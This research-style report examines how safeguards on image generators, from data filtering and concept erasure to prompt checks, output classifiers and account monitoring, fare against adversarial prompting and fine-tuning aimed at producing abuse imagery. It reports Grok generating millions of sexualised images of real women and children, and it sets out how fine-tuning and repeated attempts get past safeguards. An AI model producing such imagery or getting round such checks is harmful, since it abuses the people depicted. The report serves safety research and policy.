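# Whether safeguards on image generators survive adversarial prompts and fine-tuning on private images

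## How image generators are made, guarded and altered

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train these programs on very large collections of captioned images. Most of what people make with them is harmless, but some users make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or intimate pictures of identifiable people who never agreed to them. Developers build safeguards against both, which users can try to get past by wording prompts cleverly or by training the generator further on a private set of images.

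Safeguards depend heavily on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs only on its provider's computers, so the provider can check each request and each picture. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it produces, and run or change them on their own computer. Lawmakers have to deal with both kinds of release. The United Kingdom has created offences for generators made or adapted for abuse, and the European Union bans systems that lack reasonable safeguards.

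### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) sets out a design that many later systems follow. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, a denoising network draws a small compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and an image decoder expands the finished latent to full size. Working on the latent saves a great deal of computing. If each side shrinks by a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel picture becomes a 64 by 64 grid, with one sixty-fourth as many positions to process.

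The denoising network learns from spoiled pictures. The training software compresses an image to a latent z₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

The variable t measures how much noise has been added. As t rises, α_t shrinks and σ_t grows, until only noise is left. The network receives the noisy latent, the value of t and the encoded caption, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction. Because the caption is part of the input, the network learns to make different predictions from the same noisy latent when the caption is "a red bicycle" than when it is "a bowl of soup".

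Generation runs the other way. The program starts from pure noise, and the network predicts the noise ε̂ in it. From that prediction the program estimates a clean latent,

ẑ₀ = (z_t − σ_t ε̂) / α_t

and then puts back a slightly smaller dose of noise, giving α_next ẑ₀ + σ_next ε̂ as the starting point for the next step. Rombach and colleagues mention runs of 25 to 1,000 steps for the diffusion models of their day. After the last step the decoder produces the picture. A different patch of starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

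The prompt acts at each of these steps through cross-attention. For each position in the latent, the network computes a query Q and compares it with keys K computed from the text. It uses the match to set how much of each piece of text, represented by values V, to mix in: softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The matrices that produce Q, K and V are ordinary weights, and people often alter them to make a generator safer or to specialise it.

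The parts have changed since 2021. According to *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025), transformers, the architecture behind language models, have replaced the older U-Net as the denoising network, and developers have added larger text encoders. Flow-matching models predict a direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself, but *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that they still start from noise and apply a learned update repeatedly. Some hosted systems work differently. The 4o image generator that OpenAI (2025) put into ChatGPT is autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence.

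### Safeguards in the order in which they act

The first safeguard is to filter the data before training. Black Forest Labs (2026), which develops open-weight generators, removes several categories of nude and pornographic images from its training data, along with known CSAM, which it finds with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation. The child-safety nonprofit Thorn warned in Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* that even well-intentioned developers can end up with CSAM in their training data. However, filtering does not always prevent explicit output. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 excluded images with a high score for sexual content, but other researchers still got explicit pictures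 from the model.

Concept erasure acts on a model that already exists. The developer alters the weights so that a chosen subject no longer appears. Zheng and colleagues give a precise version of the goal. Let μ be the update that a model makes in one step, c₁ a prompt for the unwanted subject and c₂ a safe substitute. The edited model should satisfy

μ_edited(x, c₁) ≈ μ_original(x, c₂)

so that a request for c₁ moves the half-finished picture x the way the original model would have moved it for c₂. Their complaint about earlier methods is that these enforce the match on the wrong half-finished pictures, ones that the edited model does not itself pass through when it generates. Small mismatches then remain along the way, and the erasure is incomplete. Their own method trains on the edited model's actual path.

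Refusal training applies mostly to language models, because a diffusion model on its own can only output pictures. According to OpenAI, the chat model is the first safeguard in ChatGPT, because its safety training can lead it to decline a request before it calls the image generator.

Prompt checks and output classifiers are separate software around the generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that screens requests, then a monitor that examines the text and any uploaded picture, and examines the finished image again before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole arrangement with prompts that it had written to provoke violations. Of the prompts aimed at sexual content, 0.52% got a violating picture through on the model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. Only 10.4% ended in a harmless picture; the moderation software blocked the other 89.1%. For hate the proportions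 were nearly reversed, with 87.7% ending in a harmless picture. Where sexual content is concerned, then, this hosted system leans very heavily on its outer layers. (The figures do not reveal what the generator would have drawn without them, because a request that the software stops early produces no picture to grade. Automated labels also did the grading, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for version 2.6.)

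The last safeguard is account monitoring, which is useful because it can catch repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, the measure that Creţu and colleagues use. At one success in a hundred, 299 attempts give a 95% chance. A low failure rate per prompt therefore gives much less protection than it seems to against a user who keeps trying, unless someone notices the repeated attempts. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known CSAM, running a classifier to detect new material, banning the accounts involved and reporting them to the US clearinghouse for such cases.

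A download strips away about half of this.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Once someone has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | In what the weights learned | Remains, unless retraining undoes it |
| Concept erasure | In the weights | Remains, unless retraining undoes it |
| Refusal training | In the weights of whichever model received it | Remains in that model; a separate chat model stays with the provider |
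| Prompt checks | Software in front of the generator | The user can leave them out |
| Output classifiers | Software behind the generator | The user can leave them out |
| Account monitoring | The provider's service | Gone |

Zheng and colleagues designed their method for open-weight release, but they exclude retraining from the attacks they defend against because it can in principle restore a filtered or erased subject.

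### Prompting and fine-tuning

Creţu and colleagues describe the two routes to abusive output in one notation. A generator M takes a prompt p and starting noise z and returns an image, M(p, z). In direct misuse, the user chooses p and leaves M unchanged. In adaptation, the user first applies a training procedure T to get a new model, M′ = T(M), and then prompts that model. Defenders therefore try to increase the number of attempts a user needs with a hosted model, and the resources a user needs to adapt an open-weight model. Adaptation should take nearly as many resources as training a generator from scratch, but it currently takes far fewer.

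In adversarial prompting, or jailbreaking, which belongs to the first route, the user words a request so that the model produces what its safeguards should block. Security researchers use "prompt injection" to mean instructions hidden in material that the model processes. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a poster and ask an image editor to straighten it, and the editor might also add a company's logo because the poster's small print contains an instruction to do so. The user is the victim of prompt injection but the attacker in adversarial prompting. Policy texts often use "prompt injection" for both, which obscures who the attacker is. This matters for liability because almost everything at issue with abusive images is adversarial prompting by a person who wants the image.

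Fine-tuning belongs to the second route. It continues training a finished model on a smaller set of images, using the same noise-prediction task, and so shifts the weights towards what those images have in common. Artists and companies often do this to get a house style or consistent product shots. Personalisation is fine-tuning that teaches a model to depict a particular person or object. Creţu and colleagues stress that the pictures used to personalise a model for abuse need not be unlawful themselves. A rule that covers only illegal training images would therefore miss some of this abuse.

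Fine-tuning usually requires access to the model's weights, but some providers sell it as a service on models they host. These providers receive the training images and can check them. When a person fine-tunes a downloaded model at home, the images stay private, and neither the developer nor a regulator can inspect them.

### Why an adapter is a small file

Full fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much lighter way, which they developed for language models and which people now use widely on image generators. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W of the original model, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and learns only a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

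W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is a small number. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added entry by entry. With r = 1, B is a single column and A a single row, and multiplying them gives a full d × k matrix from only d + k numbers. However, BA can contain at most r independent patterns. LoRA is based on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task needs only a few.

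A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds 1,000,000 weights. At rank 4, B and A together hold 4 × (1,000 + 1,000) = 8,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. In their largest example, the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the attention matrices, and the file to be saved shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred specialised versions then needed about 354 gigabytes, instead of 35 terabytes for full copies.

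Two properties of the formula make it hard to say which model is the dangerous one. First, an adapter produces nothing by itself, because it is a list of corrections to a base model, which may be harmless. Second, the addition is reversible. A user can merge BA into W to get a complete model of the original size, then subtract BA to recover the base model.

### Combining subjects learned apart

Keeping unlawful images out of the training data does not stop a generator from producing them, because it can combine subjects that never appeared together in that data. This ability makes the technology useful. For example, a generator can draw an avocado-shaped armchair without having been trained on a picture of one. Researchers have measured this ability with harmless shapes.

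In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models from scratch on pictures of four shapes in eight colours, holding back some of the 32 shape-colour pairings. Models trained on three quarters of the pairings drew every missing one correctly. Models trained on only 11 pairings got the shape right in 93% of held-out cases and the colour in 94%. With the number of training images fixed, a wider variety of pairings improved results, while more copies of the same pairings did not.

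In the same experiments, however, the models combined shape and number badly, producing the right shape in only 10% of cases even at the highest coverage. They also did poorly with values far outside their training range, such as positions near the edge of the canvas when all the training examples sat nearer the middle, and were much better at new combinations of familiar values. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reports similar unevenness in a full-sized generator, which readily recoloured lizards and goldfish but changed the lighting or the background instead when asked for a panda in an unusual colour.

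Their own experiments with simple shapes suggest why the ability can arrive abruptly. A picture counts as correct only if every attribute is correct, so the success rates multiply. A model that gets each of three attributes right 50% of the time gets all three right about 13% of the time. At 90% each, it gets all three right about 73% of the time. Steady progress on individual attributes therefore looks like a sudden jump in correct pictures, and a test that finds no ability to combine two subjects may be a poor guide to what the same model can do after more training.

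Toy shapes are very different from photographs of people, and both groups warn against applying their numbers to large models. The argument for filtering needs only the direction of the finding, though. Creţu and colleagues observe that the US definition of CSAM joins two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that has learned each from lawful pictures may be able to combine them without having been trained on any unlawful ones. To prevent this, a developer has to remove at least one of the concepts from the training data. Black Forest Labs says it filters out nudity and pornography in general partly because a user might otherwise combine "lawful features into an unlawful composite image". Thorn and other child-safety groups recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested this remedy using a harmless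 stand-in for CSAM.

### What the American figures count

The usual evidence of scale comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse to which American companies must report suspected CSAM on their services. Its reporting channel is the CyberTipline. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page gives 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Journalists often present these as reports of AI-generated CSAM, as Zewe (2026), in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, did for MIT's news service. They are not. The count takes in any report with some link to generative AI, and NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the total for 2025:

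| Reports in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| From Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users altering a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
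| Other exploitation, such as chat-based grooming | over 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | over 133,000 |

Amazon's reports, nearly three quarters of the total, came from scans of training data. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed companies about how they report, traced the misunderstanding after Bloomberg investigated the figures for the first half of 2025. She writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The company was matching the data against fingerprints of known CSAM, at a setting loose enough to produce a high share of false alarms. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for very different reasons.

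NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a better figure for how many people use AI to make such material. It counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate it. That total is the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 in the table, so about four fifths of the reports involve people altering existing abuse files without typing a prompt. The breakdown doesn't separate fine-tuned models from ordinary ones.

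The growth since 2023 is also hard to interpret, because the earlier counts rely on the same ambiguous box. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024. If most of those had the box ticked, they would make up a large part of that year's 67,000. The count can also be too low, because nearly all CyberTipline reports come from online services, and a person who runs a downloaded model at home uses no service that could file one. Images made this way are counted only if somebody later uploads or discovers them.

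Counts of files and victims are more reliable. NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while the companies that reported them had flagged only about 11,000. In 2024 and 2025, NCMEC also counted more than 275 identified children as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

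## What users can get from hosted image generators by prompting

In June 2026, AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, tested how hard it was to get abusive pictures from image generators hosted on Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing AI models. Most of the tools it examined had almost no safeguards, and a plain request was usually enough.

### The audit of Hugging Face

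Hugging Face stores models for download and also runs "Spaces", small web apps that let anyone use a model in a browser without installing it. There were about 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026. A Space can host an open-weight model, which then runs on a server where somebody could check every request. The Space's author decides whether to add such a check and may have no connection to the model's developer.

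Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, looked for these checks in up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. They had a language model read the source code of every Space that outputs images or video, nearly 500 in all according to a letter about the audit from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). About 3% checked the finished picture, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph. The few with a check mostly used an explicit-image detector that comes with Stable Diffusion.

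Source code doesn't show whether a model's weights contain safeguards, so a Space with no checks in its code could still be harmless if its model had never learned to draw nudity. The researchers therefore tested the models behind the top nine image-editing Spaces in Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and prompted it in plain words to undress the person. Seven of the nine did. The researchers used the same wording each time and tried no adversarial prompts.

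The audit tested nine models, though press coverage, including Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026), describes them as tools. A Space with an output check might have blocked an image that its model generated. Few Spaces have such a check, so the distinction probably makes little difference to what users could get. It does affect who should fix the problem, because a Space's author can add a check in an afternoon but can't easily remove an ability from someone else's model. The nine top-ranked models also don't represent everything on the platform, and a single request isn't enough to show that the two that didn't comply are safe.

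Bouchaud and Semenzin also wanted to know what people ask for. They set up image-editing Spaces of their own, with no hint of sexual content in the branding, and logged what visitors typed for a week. The Spaces never produced a picture; every visitor got an error message. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages, which a language model sorted, with manual checks on a subset:

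- 73% of the requests were sexual, or roughly 790.
- Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Women made up 95% of those people.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 50, targeted a minor.
- Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person, so celebrities were a small part of the demand.

The researchers call the 73% a lower bound because Spaces that advertise sexual content presumably attract more of it. That makes it a lower bound only for those Spaces, and it could easily be too high for image editing in general. Stan reports that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request, which gives people a reason to try a free tool elsewhere. To protect privacy, the researchers logged no accounts or addresses, so they can't tell whether a few persistent visitors sent many of the requests. An error message encourages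 people to reword and try again, and removing exact duplicates wouldn't catch the reworded requests. It is also unclear how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

### Hugging Face's reply

Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. WIRED reported the company's response to the audit, and a Joint Economic Committee letter signed by Senator Margaret Hassan summarises it. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on it. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried, and what exactly had prevented it. A French complaint has also raised the matter with the European Commission.

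The technical objection has some force, because Spaces run code written by many people, and a filter in front of all of them would have to handle every way a Space can accept and return a picture. But a platform can also test the apps themselves, without inspecting each visitor's request. In a 5 August update to the web version of *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate imagery. The nonprofit ran it on Spaces and found some that could. Such a system wouldn't stop a determined user from finding a gap in a Space that passed, but it would have caught models that produce such imagery in response to a plain request, which is the failure the audit documented.

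### What layered checks change

A useful test of a service with working safeguards uses hostile prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a test with prompts written to draw out violations in every category the company tracks, including violence and sexual content. OpenAI let the generator produce the pictures, had an automated grader judge each one ten times, then worked out which of the violating pictures its prompt check and its image check would have caught. It tested both the standard "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request before generating the picture.

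| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to break policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

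A second check helps only if it catches pictures that the first one misses. In instant mode, the image check missed 12.7% of the violating pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If those misses were unrelated, both checks would miss 0.127 × 0.228, or 2.9%, of the violating pictures, which is about 20. They both missed 27, so their misses overlap a little more than chance would predict. Adding the prompt check still cut the number of missed pictures from 87 to 27.

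Thinking mode achieves almost the same overall result in a different way. OpenAI trained that model to turn prohibited requests into acceptable pictures, and it generated far fewer violating ones. The checks then caught a smaller share of those, plausibly because the blatant cases were already gone and only borderline ones remained. A low catch rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse system, since a high one may only mean that the generator produces many violations that are easy to catch.

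These numbers aren't directly comparable with the seven out of nine at Hugging Face. AI Forensics counted models that complied with one mild request, while OpenAI counted pictures from thousands of adversarial prompts and doesn't give a separate figure for nudity. OpenAI also graded its own system, so any picture that the grader wrongly passed would be missing from the failures. Still, the difference is very large, even though OpenAI's harder prompts bias the comparison against it. Safeguards of this kind make it harder to get images that the Hugging Face models produced on a mild request, but they don't block every attempt. Ars Technica reported in October 2026 that researchers could still induce recent OpenAI and Google image models to produce nudity.

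### Grok in January 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI had full control of its hosted chatbot, Grok, but at first used little of it. Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the result would appear publicly. From late December 2025, many users asked it to show women and children in bikinis, in sexual poses or without clothes.

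In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The surge began when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

Two organisations estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The Times ran 525,000 of them through one AI model that looked for women and another that judged whether a picture was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 images from an overlapping 11-day period. The CCDH table in The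 Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period were sexualised.

The two groups counted different things. The Times counted only women and describes its estimate as conservative. CCDH counted men, women and children, and it classed a picture as sexualised if the person was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or had fluid on them meant to look sexual. That definition would include Musk's own bikini picture. Chance explains almost none of the gap, because with a sample of 20,000 the random error on the 65% is less than one percentage point either way. Neither figure is a count of nudes or shows how many of the people pictured had agreed.

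The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images in the sample, which CCDH scaled up to more than 23,000 over 11 days. If the sample was random and the labels were right, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds further error, which can't be calculated from these numbers.

Fatimah (2026) reported in Deutsche Welle's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its company is doing. The first change the Times records came on 8 January, when X limited image creation through Grok to users who pay for certain features. This cut the volume sharply, but those users could still make the same kinds of images. X then announced that nobody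 could use Grok's X account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates that restriction to 14 January.

By then, on the lower estimate, the account had posted an average of 200,000 sexualised pictures of women a day for nine days. The fix was also partial. Conger and colleagues found that the account afterwards ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X had restricted only the public account, where outsiders could see and count the results, so users could still make sexual content privately on Grok's separate app and website. An image made in private does less harm at first to the person in it, because nobody else has seen it yet, but it also leaves no public evidence of the kind the Times and CCDH used to measure the problem.

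### Deciding what counts as intimate

X allowed one-piece swimsuits but not bikinis. CCDH classed all revealing swimwear as unacceptable, while the detector that some Spaces use flags only explicit images. Every safeguard requires someone to decide which images are unacceptable, and a better classifier doesn't remove that need, because people still have to specify what it should detect.

The decision can also be hard when a picture contains no nudity. In October 2026 The Guardian tested the removal of head coverings from pictures of people. For a woman who wears a headscarf in public, a realistic picture of her without it can be a serious violation. A detector of explicit images would pass that picture as a portrait, as its developer intended. Bouchaud and Semenzin similarly argue that people should recognise image-based abuse as abuse, and not judge it by how explicit the picture is.

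An edited picture of a woman is abusive if she didn't agree to it, but that test is difficult to build into software because consent isn't visible in the pixels. The same edit is harmless if she makes it herself to see how a haircut would look. A provider that can't verify consent has to rely on things it can observe, such as whether the picture shows a real person and how much clothing the edit removes. X's January rule does this by covering real people in revealing clothing whether or not they agreed, so it also blocks someone who wants to try on swimwear virtually. A broader rule that also covered removing headscarves would protect more people but block more ordinary edits. CSAM is simpler in one respect, since a child's agreement would not make the image lawful.

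### What a provider can do after a failure

When a hosted service lets through something it shouldn't, the provider can change its checks for every user at once, as X eventually did on one of Grok's interfaces. It can also act against the person responsible. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers using its models, recommends attaching a stable identifier to each end user, so that abuse can be traced to one person rather than a whole company's account. It also recommends rate limits, human review of the most serious flags, reports to the authorities, and bans based on device identifiers as well as usernames, because banned users often return under new names.

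In November 2026 OpenAI added a step before banning ChatGPT users who try to find abusive material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), these users now get a warning and are directed to specialist help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure or a report to the authorities. The pauses can greatly slow repeated attempts. If every failed attempt triggered one, the 299 attempts that a user needs at a success rate of one in a hundred would take almost ten months on one account. In practice the system won't notice every attempt, and some users will open new accounts.

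All of this depends on detecting the abuse. Matching against fingerprints of known CSAM can't detect new images, so providers also need classifiers that judge unfamiliar ones. OpenAI released one on 16 November, free to vetted organisations, with a separate signal for whether the material may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped to train and evaluate it. The accompanying model card (OpenAI, 2026) covers offline tests, results by demographic group, a test on live traffic and trials by outside companies. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcome the card as a first in a field where platforms have depended on a handful of classifiers with no published results.

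OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer pictures than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. The company adds that a flagged picture is about twice as likely to contain abuse, which follows from the same estimate. In a hypothetical case where the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures, 200 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find the 200, so the share of correct flags would rise from 20% to 38%. Reviewers would look at far fewer innocent family photographs. The estimate doesn't mean that the classifier finds more abuse, and comparing the two tools doesn't measure how many abusive images both miss.

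The outside trials measured different things. With the classifier at a strict, high-confidence setting, reviewers at fal, which hosts generative models, confirmed 72% of its flags as new CSAM. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but that figure partly reflects the company's own rules for banning people. Only SafetyKit, a moderation firm, measured a detection rate. It found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

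The most serious limit in the model card is that detection varies widely by race. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children about two and a half to four times as often. The cause is unclear. OpenAI depends on datasets from third parties, and US racial categories are a poor guide to what a child looks like in a photograph. Rodriguez and colleagues expect other classifiers to have similar gaps, but outsiders can't check because the developers don't publish the numbers. A platform could catch more abuse images by lowering the score at which the classifier raises a flag, but it would also flag more innocent pictures and lose part of the 48%.

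## An experiment in removing children from training data

*Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a policy paper that the nonprofit Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human, another nonprofit, and several AI companies, recommends removing children from training data that includes adult sexual content. A model that never learned what a child looks like should be unable to combine children with that content. Unlike prompt checks and image classifiers, data filtering still has an effect after someone downloads the weights.

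Creţu and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow these recommendations, but that nobody had tested whether this one, removing children from training data, works. They tested it against users who only type prompts and users who first retrain the model. They conclude that such filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight models.

### What researchers may legally test

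Testing a safeguard usually means asking the model for the prohibited output and counting how often it appears. With CSAM the test would itself be a crime. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out who may do what under US law:

| | Hold CSAM | Train software on it | Generate it to test a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Only in narrow cases | Only in narrow cases | No |
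| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only law enforcement could test a generator directly, and Kale and colleagues say agencies may lack the budget or technical expertise. Developers report either testing substitute subjects or avoiding this kind of testing.

Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses as a substitute for CSAM, with the glasses standing in for sexually explicit conduct, the second part of the US definition. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses change how a person looks and can affect whether a viewer takes that person for a child. Filtering every child out of the training data removes children in glasses but leaves adults in glasses. To draw a child in glasses, a model trained on the filtered data has to combine glasses with whatever it still learned about children.

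This is a good test of whether the filter stops the model drawing children at all, its immediate aim. If people recognise a child in the picture, the filter has failed, whatever the child is wearing. It is a much weaker test of whether the model can combine a child with sexual content. Glasses are a small object on a face, and the pictures in the study show faces and clothed people. A model might easily add glasses to a child and still do badly at a more complex scene, so the number of attempts the researchers measured is not an estimate of the number needed for CSAM. They acknowledge that they can't check how well glasses stand in for sexual content, because checking would be illegal. A good result would also have been hard to interpret, since a model that can't draw a child in glasses might still manage something else.

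### The security game

Cryptographers often define security by describing a game and asking how often an attacker wins it. Creţu and colleagues do the same for image generators. One round has four steps:

1. The adversary applies an adaptation procedure T to the model M, which gives a new model M′ = T(M). A user who can only type prompts skips this step, so M′ = M.
2. The adversary draws a prompt p and starting noise z from a chosen range of possibilities.
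3. The model generates an image, x = M′(p, z).
4. A labelling function L judges the image. The adversary wins if L(x) equals the label the adversary wanted.

The label can cover several properties at once, such as the person's apparent age, whether the picture looks like a photograph, and whether it resembles a particular child. Adding a requirement never makes winning easier. In the experiments, human raters labelled the pictures.

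Let r be the chance of winning a single round. The measure of difficulty, Q, is the smallest number of rounds n for which the chance of winning at least once reaches α:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

Suppose one prompt in five succeeds, so r = 0.2, and the adversary wants a 95% chance of at least one success, so α = 0.95. Thirteen attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.8¹³ = 94.5%, and fourteen give 95.6%, so the adversary needs Q = 14 attempts.

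When the success rate r is small, the number of attempts Q at the 95% level is about 3/r, so halving r only doubles Q. A developer who wants Q in the millions has to get r down to a few in a million, so a model that usually doesn't produce the content falls far short.

Attempts matter because they take time. The model is secure against a given adversary if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, t₂ the time needed to generate and judge one image, and t_max the period for which the developer wants the defence to hold. Creţu and colleagues suggest 20 years as an example. If each image takes ten seconds and the adversary doesn't adapt the model, 20 years is enough time for about 63 million attempts. To hold out that long, the developer would need r to be below about one in 21 million. At r = 0.2 the adversary needs 140 seconds.

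The provider of a hosted model can raise both factors of t₂ × Q. Safeguards that block more images raise Q, and rate limits or account pauses raise t₂. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't control t₂, and an adversary can either prompt the original model or adapt it, whichever is faster. Even if no prompt worked on the original, the adversary could spend t₁ once on adapting it, after which Q would be small. For the safeguards on an open-weight model to hold, t₁ alone must therefore be nearly as long as t_max. According to Creţu and colleagues, existing methods of adapting a model take less than an hour.

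The condition applies to one specified adversary at a time. Nobody can try every prompt, patch of noise and way of adapting a model, so a test can show that a defence is too weak but not that it is strong enough against everyone.

### How many children a filter misses

A developer can't pay people to check billions of pictures, so the filter has to be automatic. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 methods for detecting children, including software that estimates age from faces, models that answer questions about a picture, and programs that search captions for signs of a child. They wanted to catch drawings and partial views as well as photographs, because a model could learn a child's shape even from a sculpture.

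The best method, which used both picture and caption, found 93.9% of the child images in a labelled sample of about 10,000 pictures of people. On a second sample, drawn from a messier collection of faces, the best result was 92.4%. Koltermann's (2026) summary for the German research centre CISPA, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, gives the detection rate as about 94%, which is true only of the first sample. The researchers estimated that running the best method on the messier collection would take 11,920 days of processing and cost $23,400. They couldn't afford this, so they used a method that found 87.3%.

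Even the best detector would miss millions of pictures in a commercial-scale training set. The English part of LAION, a public collection that developers have used to train image generators, has 2.3 billion pairs of images and captions (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*). If 7% of those pictures show children, as in the first of the two collections, about 161 million do, and a filter that misses 6% of them would leave almost 10 million.

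Filtering leaves far more pictures of children in the training data than a model seems to need to learn to draw them. Verma and colleagues counted how often hundreds of individual faces and art styles appeared in the training data of existing generators, and found that the generators began to imitate them recognisably at between 200 and 600 images. To leave no more than 600 of the 161 million child pictures, a detector would have to find 99.9996% of them. The comparison is rough, because "child" is a broad category and a model may not learn it at the same rate as one person's face. The pictures that a detector misses may also teach a model unusually little, for example because the child is far from the camera. Creţu and colleagues propose finding out which pictures teach a model to draw children, so that developers can concentrate on detecting those.

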